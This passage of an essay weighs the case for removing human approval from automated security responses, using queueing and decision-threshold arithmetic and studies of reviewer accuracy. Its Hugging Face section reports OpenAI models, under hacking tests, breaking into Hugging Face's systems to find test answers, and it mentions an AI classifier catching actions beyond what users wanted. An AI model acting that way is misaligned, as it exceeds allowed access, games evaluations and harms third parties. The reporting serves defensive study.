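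The same formula supports part of the sellers' argument. When the analyst is busy 95% of the time, the wait is 95 minutes. If alerts arrive faster than the analyst can handle them, the queue grows until the rush ends. An attack that sets off thousands of alerts can therefore overwhelm a team that copes well on an ordinary day, however quickly its analysts think about each alert.

Once the queue is gone, the approval costs five minutes. Those minutes matter only if the attacker breaks out after the software could have acted alone and before it acts with approval, which in the example means between the fifth minute and the tenth. A 27-second breakout beats both arrangements, and a 29-minute breakout loses to both. More generally, let detection, queue, decision and action take *D*, *Q*, *H* and *A*, and let the attacker need time *T*. Removing the decision changes the outcome only when

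*D* + *Q* + *A* < *T* ≤ *D* + *Q* + *H* + *A*.

The benefit of dropping approval is the share of attacks in that window multiplied by the harm they would do. A ten-minute response with approval is fast enough for the nine invented intruders who break out after 12 minutes, so removing approval gains nothing in their case. It would gain a great deal if they broke out after eight minutes.

Attackers have far more time at a company with no night shift. If the clerk's alert comes in at 3:14 a.m. and the first analyst arrives at 8:30, it goes unanswered for more than five hours, and nearly every attacker will succeed. The company can let software lock the account, pay a managed service to watch overnight, or have severe alerts wake somebody up. Automatic lockouts may well be the cheapest option. If so, the argument for them is about the price of night staff and has little to do with how fast a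 person can make a decision.

Software isn't always quick enough either. Sevii's agents typically spend minutes on a compromised laptop, though they isolate it before they finish. An agent that searches several sets of records before acting would probably be too slow to stop the 27-second intruder, even if it didn't need a person's approval. A rule that blocks the suspicious step as it happens could be fast enough, but somebody has to choose that rule beforehand.

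Responding within the breakout time doesn't always prevent the harm either. In the intrusion where the attacker began copying data after four minutes, a five-minute response would have confined the intruder to one machine but come too late to protect some of the files. A lockout can also be incomplete. If the payroll thief has a second stolen password, disabling the clerk's account at 3:11 a.m. only alerts the thief that someone is watching. For this reason Unit 42 recommends playbooks that revoke credentials, end sessions and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. There is good reason to automate these steps, since a person clicking through five systems would leave gaps, but one person's approval could start the whole sequence.

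### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into its systems and worked there over a weekend with no human directing its individual steps. The company published unusually detailed timings, which can be used to test the argument from speed.

Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical account of the attack, two weeks after the attack ended. The accompanying replay on its site shows 17,613 recorded actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks these down by day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, adds the dates on which each company went public about the attack.

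| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | First recorded action at 02:28 UTC; 3,779 actions that day |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 actions |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 actions |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 actions |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 actions; the security team cuts network access, and the last action follows at 14:14 UTC |
| Thursday 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
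| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| Monday 27 | Hugging Face publishes the technical account |

The attack lasted about four and a half days, and the agent spent roughly two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure. On the busiest day it took an action every 11 seconds on average, a pace no human intruder could keep up. But the attack as a whole was slow compared with a 27-second breakout, partly because most of what the agent tried didn't work.

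Software gave the first warning. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security records. Connecting several of those signals revealed the break-in. The disclosure appeared on a Thursday and dates the detection to "earlier this week", so the company probably recognised the attack on the Monday or shortly before, after most of the 17,600 actions had taken place.

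Several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, noze reports, but the alerts were never raised to the severity they should have had and did not page anyone in time. Afterwards, the company changed its detection and alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The wording suggests that weekends had been part of the problem, and the agent did nearly two-thirds of its work on the Saturday and Sunday.

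Nothing in the published record suggests that the software was ready to act and had to wait for permission. The agent had been inside for about 60 hours. Five minutes spent deciding whether to cut it off would have been about 0.1% of that time, and a full hour would have been less than 2%. The delay came from detection and from the failure to wake anyone, so removing the approval step would not have shortened it.

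A product with no human in the loop might not have done better. If it acted only on high-severity alerts, it would have done nothing that weekend, because the alerts were not rated that high. If it acted on weaker signals, it might have cut the agent off on Saturday, but it would also have acted on harmless activity, which produces weak signals every day. A more promising design is a defensive agent that investigates each weak signal as it arrives and connects them sooner. Hugging Face was already using AI for some of this work, and a better version could have phoned a person as easily as it could have triggered an automatic shutdown.

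The lesson Hugging Face drew was more about volume than reaction time. "Volume is what changes the defensive problem," it wrote in the technical account, because its defenders had to connect thousands of faint signals while the agent kept trying new approaches, and the successful attempts were lost among the failed ones. This is the overloaded queue from the formula above, and it is a strong case for letting software read the alerts. AI also sped up the investigation, which Hugging Face finished in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, and the investigation would have gone faster if the team had not had to switch to an open model on its own machines.

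Finding out who was responsible took much longer than stopping the attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attacker was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, and the models went looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. They ran the attack from machines in a third party's account at the cloud company Modal Labs, whose own infrastructure was not compromised. Citing Reuters, Forlini writes that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of its models' involvement only over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face went public. By then nine days had passed since the first action in the attack.

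Hugging Face could contain the attack on the Monday by cutting off its own network, without knowing who the attacker was. A response aimed at the attacker's apparent location would have hit a bystander's rented machines.

The agent was looking for test answers, not trying to damage the company. A ransomware gang with the same access might have done serious damage by Saturday night, and a page on Monday would then have been useless. This strengthens the case for acting within minutes, even at weekends, but not the case against asking a person first, as long as someone can be reached in time.

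### Floods of traffic

The argument from speed is strongest for defenses against floods of junk traffic. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, thousands of hijacked machines send so much data to a website that genuine visitors can't get through. Companies such as Cloudflare intercept traffic bound for a website and drop the junk before it arrives.

In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) stopped 18.2 million such floods at the network level, or about 8,226 an hour, and 96% of them ended in under ten minutes. In the first half of the year, the share was 90.6% (Cloudflare, 2026). These figures don't show how far under ten minutes the floods ended, but Cloudflare's report on the third quarter of 2025 noted that a short attack may last only a few seconds. The company says of its filters that "autonomy is the point," since most attacks end long before an analyst could see the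 alert.

The argument from speed is right about floods because each of its premises holds. The ten-minute response in the invented example would arrive after 96% of these attacks were over. Software can recognise and drop the traffic within seconds. The harm happens while the flood lasts, so filtering it early prevents most of the harm. Human decisions would also be the bottleneck. At five minutes each, 8,226 decisions an hour would keep almost 700 analysts busy around the clock, most of them approving the same obvious answer.

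Longer floods leave time for people to respond. Cloudflare recorded one that lasted 49.7 hours, launched from devices infected with variants of the Mirai malware, and engineers could have adjusted the filters many times during it. But if 4% of the quarter's floods lasted ten minutes or more, there were still over 300 of these longer floods an hour. People can set the rules, watch for trouble and handle the occasional difficult case, but they can't approve each block.

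Cloudflare sells this protection, and its figures describe floods that its filters handled. An attacker who sees that a website is still up may stop early, so an unprotected site might face longer attacks. But even if many floods lasted half an hour, waiting for approval would mean half an hour offline for no obvious benefit.

Much of the case depends on how mild the action is. The filter drops some traffic for a few minutes, and a visitor blocked by mistake can often reload the page. Cloudflare's success is good evidence that software can be trusted with a small, brief action it must take millions of times, and it applies well to similar actions, such as blocking an internet address for an hour. It is much weaker support for automating lockouts, which do more harm when wrong and often rest on ambiguous evidence.

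### Hutchins's objection

In 2017, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself from computer to computer. In his September blog post *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he calls false two claims he hears from sellers: that AI has only now brought attackers up to "machine speed", and that only AI can stop them.

The history Hutchins cites is hard to dispute. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, fast enough for one infected machine to become more than 16,000 in two minutes. The worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers. None of these worms used AI, and language models are among the slowest forms of automation. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could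 have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a simple "hello".

These examples support part of the sellers' argument, since nobody could have approved each response to SQL Slammer in time. But Hutchins concludes that a company shouldn't depend on responding at all. He argues that measures taken beforehand can stop even the fastest attack, and that none of them needs AI. For example, a worm can't enter through a flaw that the company has already repaired, however fast it spreads.

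CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives similar advice about the latest attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), its alert from 30 November, says that AI attack tools don't change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. Its first recommendations are preventive: connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates promptly, using login methods that resist phishing, and giving each account only the access it needs. Panelists at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, disagreed about how much the Hugging Face case changes, but they agreed that nothing in the attack was new. The same measures would stop the payroll clerk's thief, because a stolen password is of little use if the login also requires a physical key on the clerk's keyring.

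The best reply to Hutchins is that the old worms were fast but couldn't adapt. SQL Slammer did the same thing to every machine, so one repair stopped it everywhere. An AI agent that finds one route closed can try hundreds of others. CISA says the new tools increase the variety of attack paths as well as the speed and scale of attacks. At Hugging Face, most of the agent's attempts failed, but a few worked, and together they were enough for the attack to succeed. Preventing such attacks requires securing nearly every route, and large companies always have some old server or forgotten account that nobody has secured.

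Prevention also can't fix a flaw that defenders don't know about. CrowdStrike reports that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, presumably counting only vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, since most never are. In those cases, prompt updates would not have kept the attacker out, though limits on what each account can reach would still have reduced the damage.

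Hutchins also wrote in September that most criminals had not yet adopted generative AI, because they prefer to buy ready-made tools that already work. By the end of November, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving AI attack tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. These incidents could still be a small share of all attacks, so he may be right about most criminals, but defenders can no longer treat such attacks as hypothetical.

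So prevention should come first, but it will sometimes fail, and a company then needs to contain the intruder quickly. That is a good reason to automate, but only sometimes a good reason to remove the person. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency wants "tighter access controls and advance authorization" alongside faster containment. Advance authorisation resembles Ghanem's action envelope. A manager could, for example, authorise software in advance to disable any ordinary staff account that shows both a login from an unexpected country and a new rule forwarding mail outside the company. This would cover the payroll clerk's account.

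Closing the account automatically saves the five minutes and the queue. A person has still chosen the rule, but no one checks the particular login before the account closes. Whether that check is worth a delay depends on how often it would catch a mistake.

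## Whether a human reviewer catches the machine's mistakes

The second argument for removing the approval step is that the reviewer adds a delay and catches almost nothing, which would matter even if attackers were slow. An analyst who has approved two hundred lockouts this month, nearly all of them correct, is likely to approve the next one after a glance. If the analyst would approve the wrong ones too, the company has paid for a night shift and received no protection. It may be worse off than with no review, because a tired analyst sometimes refuses a correct lockout, and because managers who think someone is checking may let the software take more drastic actions.

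### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Part of the problem is alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues use the term when analysts leave too many alerts unopened, mistake too many harmless ones for attacks, or become much less accurate as a shift goes on. Tired analysts silence whole categories of alerts or read only those with a high severity score, so they can miss an intruder who triggers only the alerts they ignore.

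Automation bias, which means following a machine's advice against other evidence, can affect a well-rested analyst too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. Approving the payroll clerk's lockout with the clerk's hotel booking open on the screen is an error of commission, while never looking at the forwarding rule because the software raised no alarm is an error of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI. In a SOC, approving a lockout may take one click, while refusing it means investigating the case and explaining the refusal.

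The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" describes how people who supervise automated industrial plants gradually lose the skill to run them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. But an operator who rarely does the job by hand gets worse at it, and a newcomer never learns it. More reliable automation adds to the problem because it gives operators less practice. Software that closes dull security alerts similarly removes training for junior analysts, who learn what an attack looks like by working through them.

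There are early signs of this dependence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) quotes an analyst at a university SOC as saying "I don't work tickets without the Companion", an AI assistant introduced only a few months earlier. The remark shows reliance, but not yet a loss of skill. Bainbridge's argument also gives a company little reason to remove the reviewer, because its staff would then get even less practice and would still have to take over in an emergency.

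### What people do with approval requests

The largest measurements of how often people approve a machine's requests come from programming. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

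A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Measuring attention requires planting a request that should be refused. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests.

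Anthropic also tested a classifier, an AI model that checks each action before it happens, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so in this experiment adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the total blocked to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing human approval with the classifier by default, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. People with more at stake may do better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias among experts doing their own kind of work than among paid crowd workers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from West Point, the US military academy, were less likely than the general public to follow wrong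 AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and corrected 29 of their own mistakes after seeing the AI's advice. Time pressure made the errors caused by wrong advice more severe but no more frequent.

### Analysts and AI on the same emails

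Microsoft tested 167 professional security analysts in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, meaning messages that try to trick the reader into revealing a password or opening something harmful. One group worked without AI, a second saw the verdicts of Microsoft's phishing agent with short explanations, and a third received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an AI had arranged them.

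The agent had judged all 93 emails in the pool correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for the analysts to catch. Each analyst's queue contained two false verdicts attributed to the agent, an attack marked harmless and a harmless email marked malicious.

When the AI agent wrongly labeled attacks "harmless", analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of them, while analysts without the AI missed 17%. This is strong evidence of automation bias among professionals doing ordinary work. But some of their trust was reasonable, because the researchers had told them that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right. They also caught the other 54% of these attacks, which the agent alone would have let through.

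The other planted mistake, flagging a harmless email as malicious, is closer to a wrongful lockout. Analysts using the agent accepted 54% of these false flags, while the group without AI judged 48% of the same emails malicious, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysts using the agent also rejected 12% of its correct flags. If 80 of 100 flags were correct, which is about what Microsoft finds on larger samples, reviewers would stop about 9 of the 20 wrong actions and about 10 of the 80 right ones. Even ignoring the delay, requiring their approval would then help only if a wrong action did more harm than a missed attack. That probably isn't true of deleting one email, but it might be true of shutting down a hospital's prescription server.

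Bono's data also allow a comparison of analysts alone, the agent alone and both together. When the two work together, as in Microsoft's product, analysts review only the emails that the agent classifies as malicious.

| Who decides | Share of flagged emails that were attacks | Share of attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 42% | 79% |
| Agent alone, actual verdicts | 100% | 100% |
| Agent, then analysts, actual verdicts | 100% | 88% |
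| Agent alone, assuming 80% accuracy on both measures | 80% | 80% |
| Agent, then analysts, same assumption | 88% | 70% |

The perfect score is based on only 11 attacks, so the last two rows are more realistic. With human review, a smaller share of the emails flagged as attacks are false alarms, but more real attacks are missed. On F1, which combines the two measures, the agent alone would score 0.80, the agent with review 0.77 and the analysts alone 0.53. If Microsoft's test of its own product is representative, a company that cared equally about both kinds of error would have little reason to keep the reviewer, at least for phishing emails.

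*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) reaches a more optimistic result with a mathematical model. As analysts go from reviewing few alerts to reviewing all of them, the share of harmless activity that leads to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, while the share of attacks caught falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. Fewer attacks are caught because the model's analyst recognises only 90% of the 98.4% that the system flags. The reduction in mistaken actions is harder to believe, because it implies that the analyst lets through only about 5% of the system's false alarms, whereas Bono's analysts let through 54%.

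Other recent experiments measure how well AI triages alone but don't test analysts on the same alerts. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. The paper compares these rates with 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced analysts, but those ranges come from general SOC data.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested six designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. Five common designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. A new design, AIDA, missed 3.1% of them and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The test was easier than it sounds because two detection rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts.

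### Do people and AI work better together?

Research on other kinds of work suggests that Bono's result is not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. An effect of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an analyst does at an approval step.

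The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54. When the person was better, the two together outperformed the person alone by 0.46. In one set of experiments, people and an AI judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know the subject better are also better at judging when to ignore the machine.

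The 2024 result could have been a product of older AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss returned in the same team's update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which drew on 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but where experiments had also tested the AI alone, the combinations trailed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents did most of the update's searching and data extraction, and the human checks were small.

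Dividing a task between people and AI worked better, although that finding is exploratory. This is a reason to give analysts the questions they can answer best, such as whether a clerk is on holiday, rather than have them repeat the software's whole judgement. The averages also don't account for how much the stakes differ between tasks. A SOC reviewer who usually adds nothing could still be worth the wages by stopping one disastrous shutdown.

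In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with an AI generally outperformed both unassisted people and the AI alone, and they caught most of its mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar gain from combining human and machine diagnoses, because the two make different errors. But an analyst who sees the software's verdict before forming their own is more likely to repeat its error.

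### What the 2026 survey of alert screening found

Ndichu and colleagues concluded in their 2026 survey that the evidence "does not yet support fully autonomous AI decision-making" in security-critical SOC work. They reviewed 87 core studies of tools ranging from simple alert filters to language models. Sixty-five studies used public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and 13 had limited data or none. Only nine used real SOC data or took place in a working SOC. Six of the nine were peer-reviewed tests that involved analysts, two were weaker evidence from a vendor and a preprint, and one measured alerts without trying to improve anything.

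The conclusion is therefore about missing evidence and doesn't show that autonomous systems fail. The search also ended in April 2026, before many of this year's results appeared. Even so, only one of the 87 studies documented a method that worked in more than one environment, and some of the survey's authors wrote that study.

The evidence for human review is no better than the evidence for automation, so a cautious buyer can't treat the approval step as the proven option. Rheault et al. (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, call human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in their field. In the only directly relevant test they found, which was tiny, experts accepted deliberately misleading threat reports as readily as real ones.

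### Why weak review may still be worth keeping

Poor review justifies changing the check but not removing it. Anthropic replaced the human reviewer with a second model rather than letting its programming tool run every command. The details of such a check matter. When Tsegai and colleagues had an AI reconsider its own decisions, it corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into mistakes. A separate judge in their new design corrected 31 mistakes without making any correct decisions wrong. A seller who removes the analyst should be able to say what independent check remains.

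Human reviewers can also supply facts that the software lacks. An IT team that moves thousands of files overnight may look like a thief, and so may a travelling executive who signs in from abroad. In the university study, the AI assistant investigated alerts and drafted reports but couldn't change anything in the network. Across 108 tickets, analysts kept at least part of its text in 91% but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved a tool that makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students there often use it, but the assistant had no record of this.

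Nobody independently checked whether the analysts were right, and the SOC's managers had given access only to experienced staff. Still, a more capable model with the same records would have lacked the same fact. This reason for human review largely disappears if the company writes such facts down and connects the software to its travel bookings and calendar of planned changes, or if the reviewer works for an outside service and knows no more than the software. Knowing such facts can also mislead a reviewer. If a thief uses the executive's password during a real business trip, a reviewer who knows about the trip may wrongly conclude that the login is innocent.

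A person can also veto an action. In a simulated exercise by Mohsin and colleagues, analysts supervising an AI agent reversed blocks it had made unintentionally. Reversing an action afterward doesn't work if the action wiped a disk, or if lockouts come too fast for anyone to read.

The third benefit is a record, but software can log its actions in more detail than a person who clicks "approve". Human records are useful when they include reasons, but they can still leave things out. In 26 of the university's 108 tickets, the analyst deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report. The analyst may have resolved the uncertainty, but a later investigator would not know it had existed. A signature also gives the company a person to blame, but it doesn't show whether the decision was right.

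Companies can improve review by requesting fewer approvals. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests to run single commands but 39% of its proposed plans. Some of those refusals were surely matters of taste, but people seem to pay more attention when a request matters. In a SOC, a single request to approve a whole lockout sequence might therefore get more attention than a separate request for each step. There is also some support for Ghanem's rule that approvers reach a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this order reduced over-reliance, as did explanations that were easy to verify. When the university's assistant began attaching screenshots of its sources, analysts used it far more, though the study didn't test whether they caught more errors.

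Sending reviewers fewer cases creates a new problem, because the software usually selects them. If it escalates only low-confidence cases, nobody sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Four of the five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches found no records, as if the lack of records proved there was no attack. An analyst who sees only escalated cases would never learn of those attacks. Reviewers should therefore spend part of their time checking a random sample of dismissed alerts, though attacks are so rare that a small sample will contain few.

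A company can also test its own reviewers, as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a lockout request that they should refuse. If they approve nearly all of these even after the company has cut the number of requests and improved the evidence, the approval step gives a false sense of security. The company could then reasonably drop it for ordinary accounts that staff can quickly restore. For more dangerous actions, it would need a better check before dropping the approval step. Anthropic found that an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which its AI had gone beyond what the user wanted. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

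## False alarms and when to act without waiting

When a security product acts without approval, every false alarm leads to action against an innocent employee or an uncompromised machine. Whether a company can accept this depends on how many of its alarms are false and how much harm a wrong action does compared with a delay.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's computers record 1,000,000 events a day and that 20 of them belong to attacks. The company's detector catches 95% of the malicious events and flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, which sounds excellent. On an average day it raises

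- 0.95 × 20 = 19 true alerts, and
- 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

The detector's precision, the share of alerts that concern real attacks, is 19 / (19 + 1,000), or about 1.9%. Catching all 20 malicious events would raise this only to 2.0%, because the large number of harmless events would still produce 1,000 false alarms. To reach 99% precision with 19 true alarms a day, the detector could raise only about one false alarm every five days, or about one for every five million harmless events.

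Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the base-rate fallacy to intrusion detection in 2000, using the example of a small network with a couple of dozen users and two intrusions a day. The base rate is how common something is before anyone tests for it, and the fallacy is to ignore it. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson expected the problem to persist because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks. The 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one large SOC suggests that Axelsson was right.

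The same arithmetic makes silence trustworthy. Of the 998,981 events that the invented detector doesn't flag, only one is malicious.

A second signal can greatly improve precision. Before any alarm, the odds that an event is malicious are about 1 to 50,000. An alarm multiplies those odds by 0.95 / 0.001, or 950, to about 1 to 53. A second alarm of the same quality multiplies them by 950 again, to 18 to 1, which is a precision of 95%. This works only if the two alarms have independent causes. A holiday abroad would explain both the payroll clerk's foreign login and its odd hour, but it wouldn't explain a new rule forwarding mail outside the company.

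*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares detection methods in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Rules that judged each event separately found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%. A method that added up weak signals about the same person or machine, and gave less weight to signals that fired often, found 49% of attacks with no more than ten false alarms a day.

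Waiting for a second signal delays the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a defender should wait after an alarm before acting. In its simulations, a simplified version of the best policy did better than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

### What SOC staff mean by a false alarm

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst who said 99% of alarms were false and added that "we still have to look at them". Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 18 agreed that detecting an attack and doing the initial analysis required a human. Estimates of how many alerts were real threats varied widely. One respondent estimated one in every 100 alerts investigated,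 and another estimated 50 in every 200.

These answers describe an earlier generation of tools, and only two of the survey's respondents used any based on machine learning. But the distinction the study's interviewees drew between false alarms and "benign triggers" is still useful. In a benign trigger, the rule works as its writer intended, but the activity has an innocent explanation. Most of the lead analyst's 99% were benign triggers.

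One company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes data, so every sale set off the alarm for an attack that slips database commands into a website. A current language model could probably identify these orders as furniture sales. Other benign triggers are harder to judge. A tool may correctly report that a computer runs an old, vulnerable version of Java, but the company keeps that version because an important program needs it. Software that removed the old Java on its own would break that program.

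False alarms make staff reluctant to let tools act. In 2013, attackers planted malware at the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new security tool detected the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this setting normal, because most SOCs distrust their tools too much to risk an automated decision that disrupts the business.

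The Target breach is a good example for sellers because the software correctly detected malware and people ignored the warning. But nobody knows how many harmless files the tool would have deleted in the months before if automatic deletion had been on, and the attackers could have returned with different malware after losing the first file.

### The threshold for acting at once

A company can reasonably act automatically on alerts that are mostly wrong if a mistaken action does little harm and waiting would do a lot.

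Let *p* be the probability that an alert concerns a real attack, and *C* the loss from acting on a false alarm. The alternative to acting immediately is to wait for a reviewer who is slow but always right. If the attack is real, waiting adds a loss *L*, which is only the damage done during the wait because the reviewer eventually stops the attack.

Acting at once costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and waiting costs *pL*. Acting is therefore better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

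*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient immediately or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives the probabilities of disease at which to withhold treatment, test, or treat without testing. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the treatment threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C* gives the formula above.

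Two invented cases show how much the threshold can vary. The last two rows apply the rule to alerts with the 1.9% precision calculated earlier.

| | Isolating a laptop | Stopping a production database |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful action, *C* | $200 | $500,000 |
| Loss that waiting allows, *L* | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Threshold, *C* / (*C* + *L*) | 0.4% | 33% |
| Average cost of acting on a 1.9% alert | $196 | $491,000 |
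| Average cost of waiting on a 1.9% alert | $932 | $18,600 |

The company should isolate the laptop even though the alert is probably false, but it should leave the database running until someone has investigated. The laptop case is sellers' best answer to the base-rate problem, because acting automatically is worthwhile there even though 98% of the actions are mistakes.

The result depends heavily on *L*, which a company can reduce by reviewing alerts sooner. If paging an analyst cuts the loss during the wait from $50,000 to $4,000, the laptop's threshold rises to 4.8%, so an alert with 1.9% precision no longer justifies isolation.

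The cost of each mistake also rises with the number of mistakes. Following the rule for every alert would wrongly isolate about 1,000 laptops a day. If each isolation cost $200, the total would be $200,000, against $950,000 of losses avoided, and the policy would be profitable. But in a company with 5,000 laptops, each employee would lose the use of theirs about once a week. The help desk would fall behind, each interruption would last longer, and employees would start looking for ways around the software, so a wrongful isolation would soon cost far more than $200.

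Deciding when to act may be a task for software. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (2020) calculates the best responses for a tiny simulated network with unreliable sensors. In one example, the false-positive rate was 10% and the attacker usually did nothing, so the defender could wait and keep observing. Even then, the best plan had to allow for the possibility that repeated false alarms were hiding a machine the attacker had taken over. The paper argues that such decisions are probably too subtle for a person to make in a hurry.

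### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far the reviewer has never been wrong, unlike the analysts in the previous section. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, includes the errors of a medical test in the comparison, and the same method works for a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer approves a fraction *f* of wrongful actions and dismisses a fraction *m* of real attacks, and each dismissed attack costs a further *M* because nobody stops it. Waiting now costs *p*(*L* + *mM*) + (1 − *p*)*fC*, and acting at once is better when

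*p* > (1 − *f*)*C* / [(1 − *f*)*C* + *L* + *mM*].

Both kinds of error lower the threshold, because they make it less useful to wait for the reviewer.

In a field study by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), 12 SOC employees judged real alarms correctly in 83% of cases. If the database's reviewer errs 17% of the time in both directions, and a dismissed attack costs a further $5 million, the precision threshold for automatic action falls from 33% to 18%. With the error rates of Bono's analysts, who accepted 54% of false flags and rejected 12% of correct ones, it would fall to 13%. Poor review considerably strengthens the case for automatic action, but 13% is still far above the 1.9% precision of the invented alerts.

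Review also takes work, which the formula leaves out. Reviewing 1,019 alerts a day at five minutes each would take 85 hours, or more than ten analysts working full shifts. For this reason, Pauker and Kassirer's approach includes a lower threshold, below which even a test isn't worthwhile. A SOC that ignores the alerts least likely to be real threats is roughly applying that threshold.

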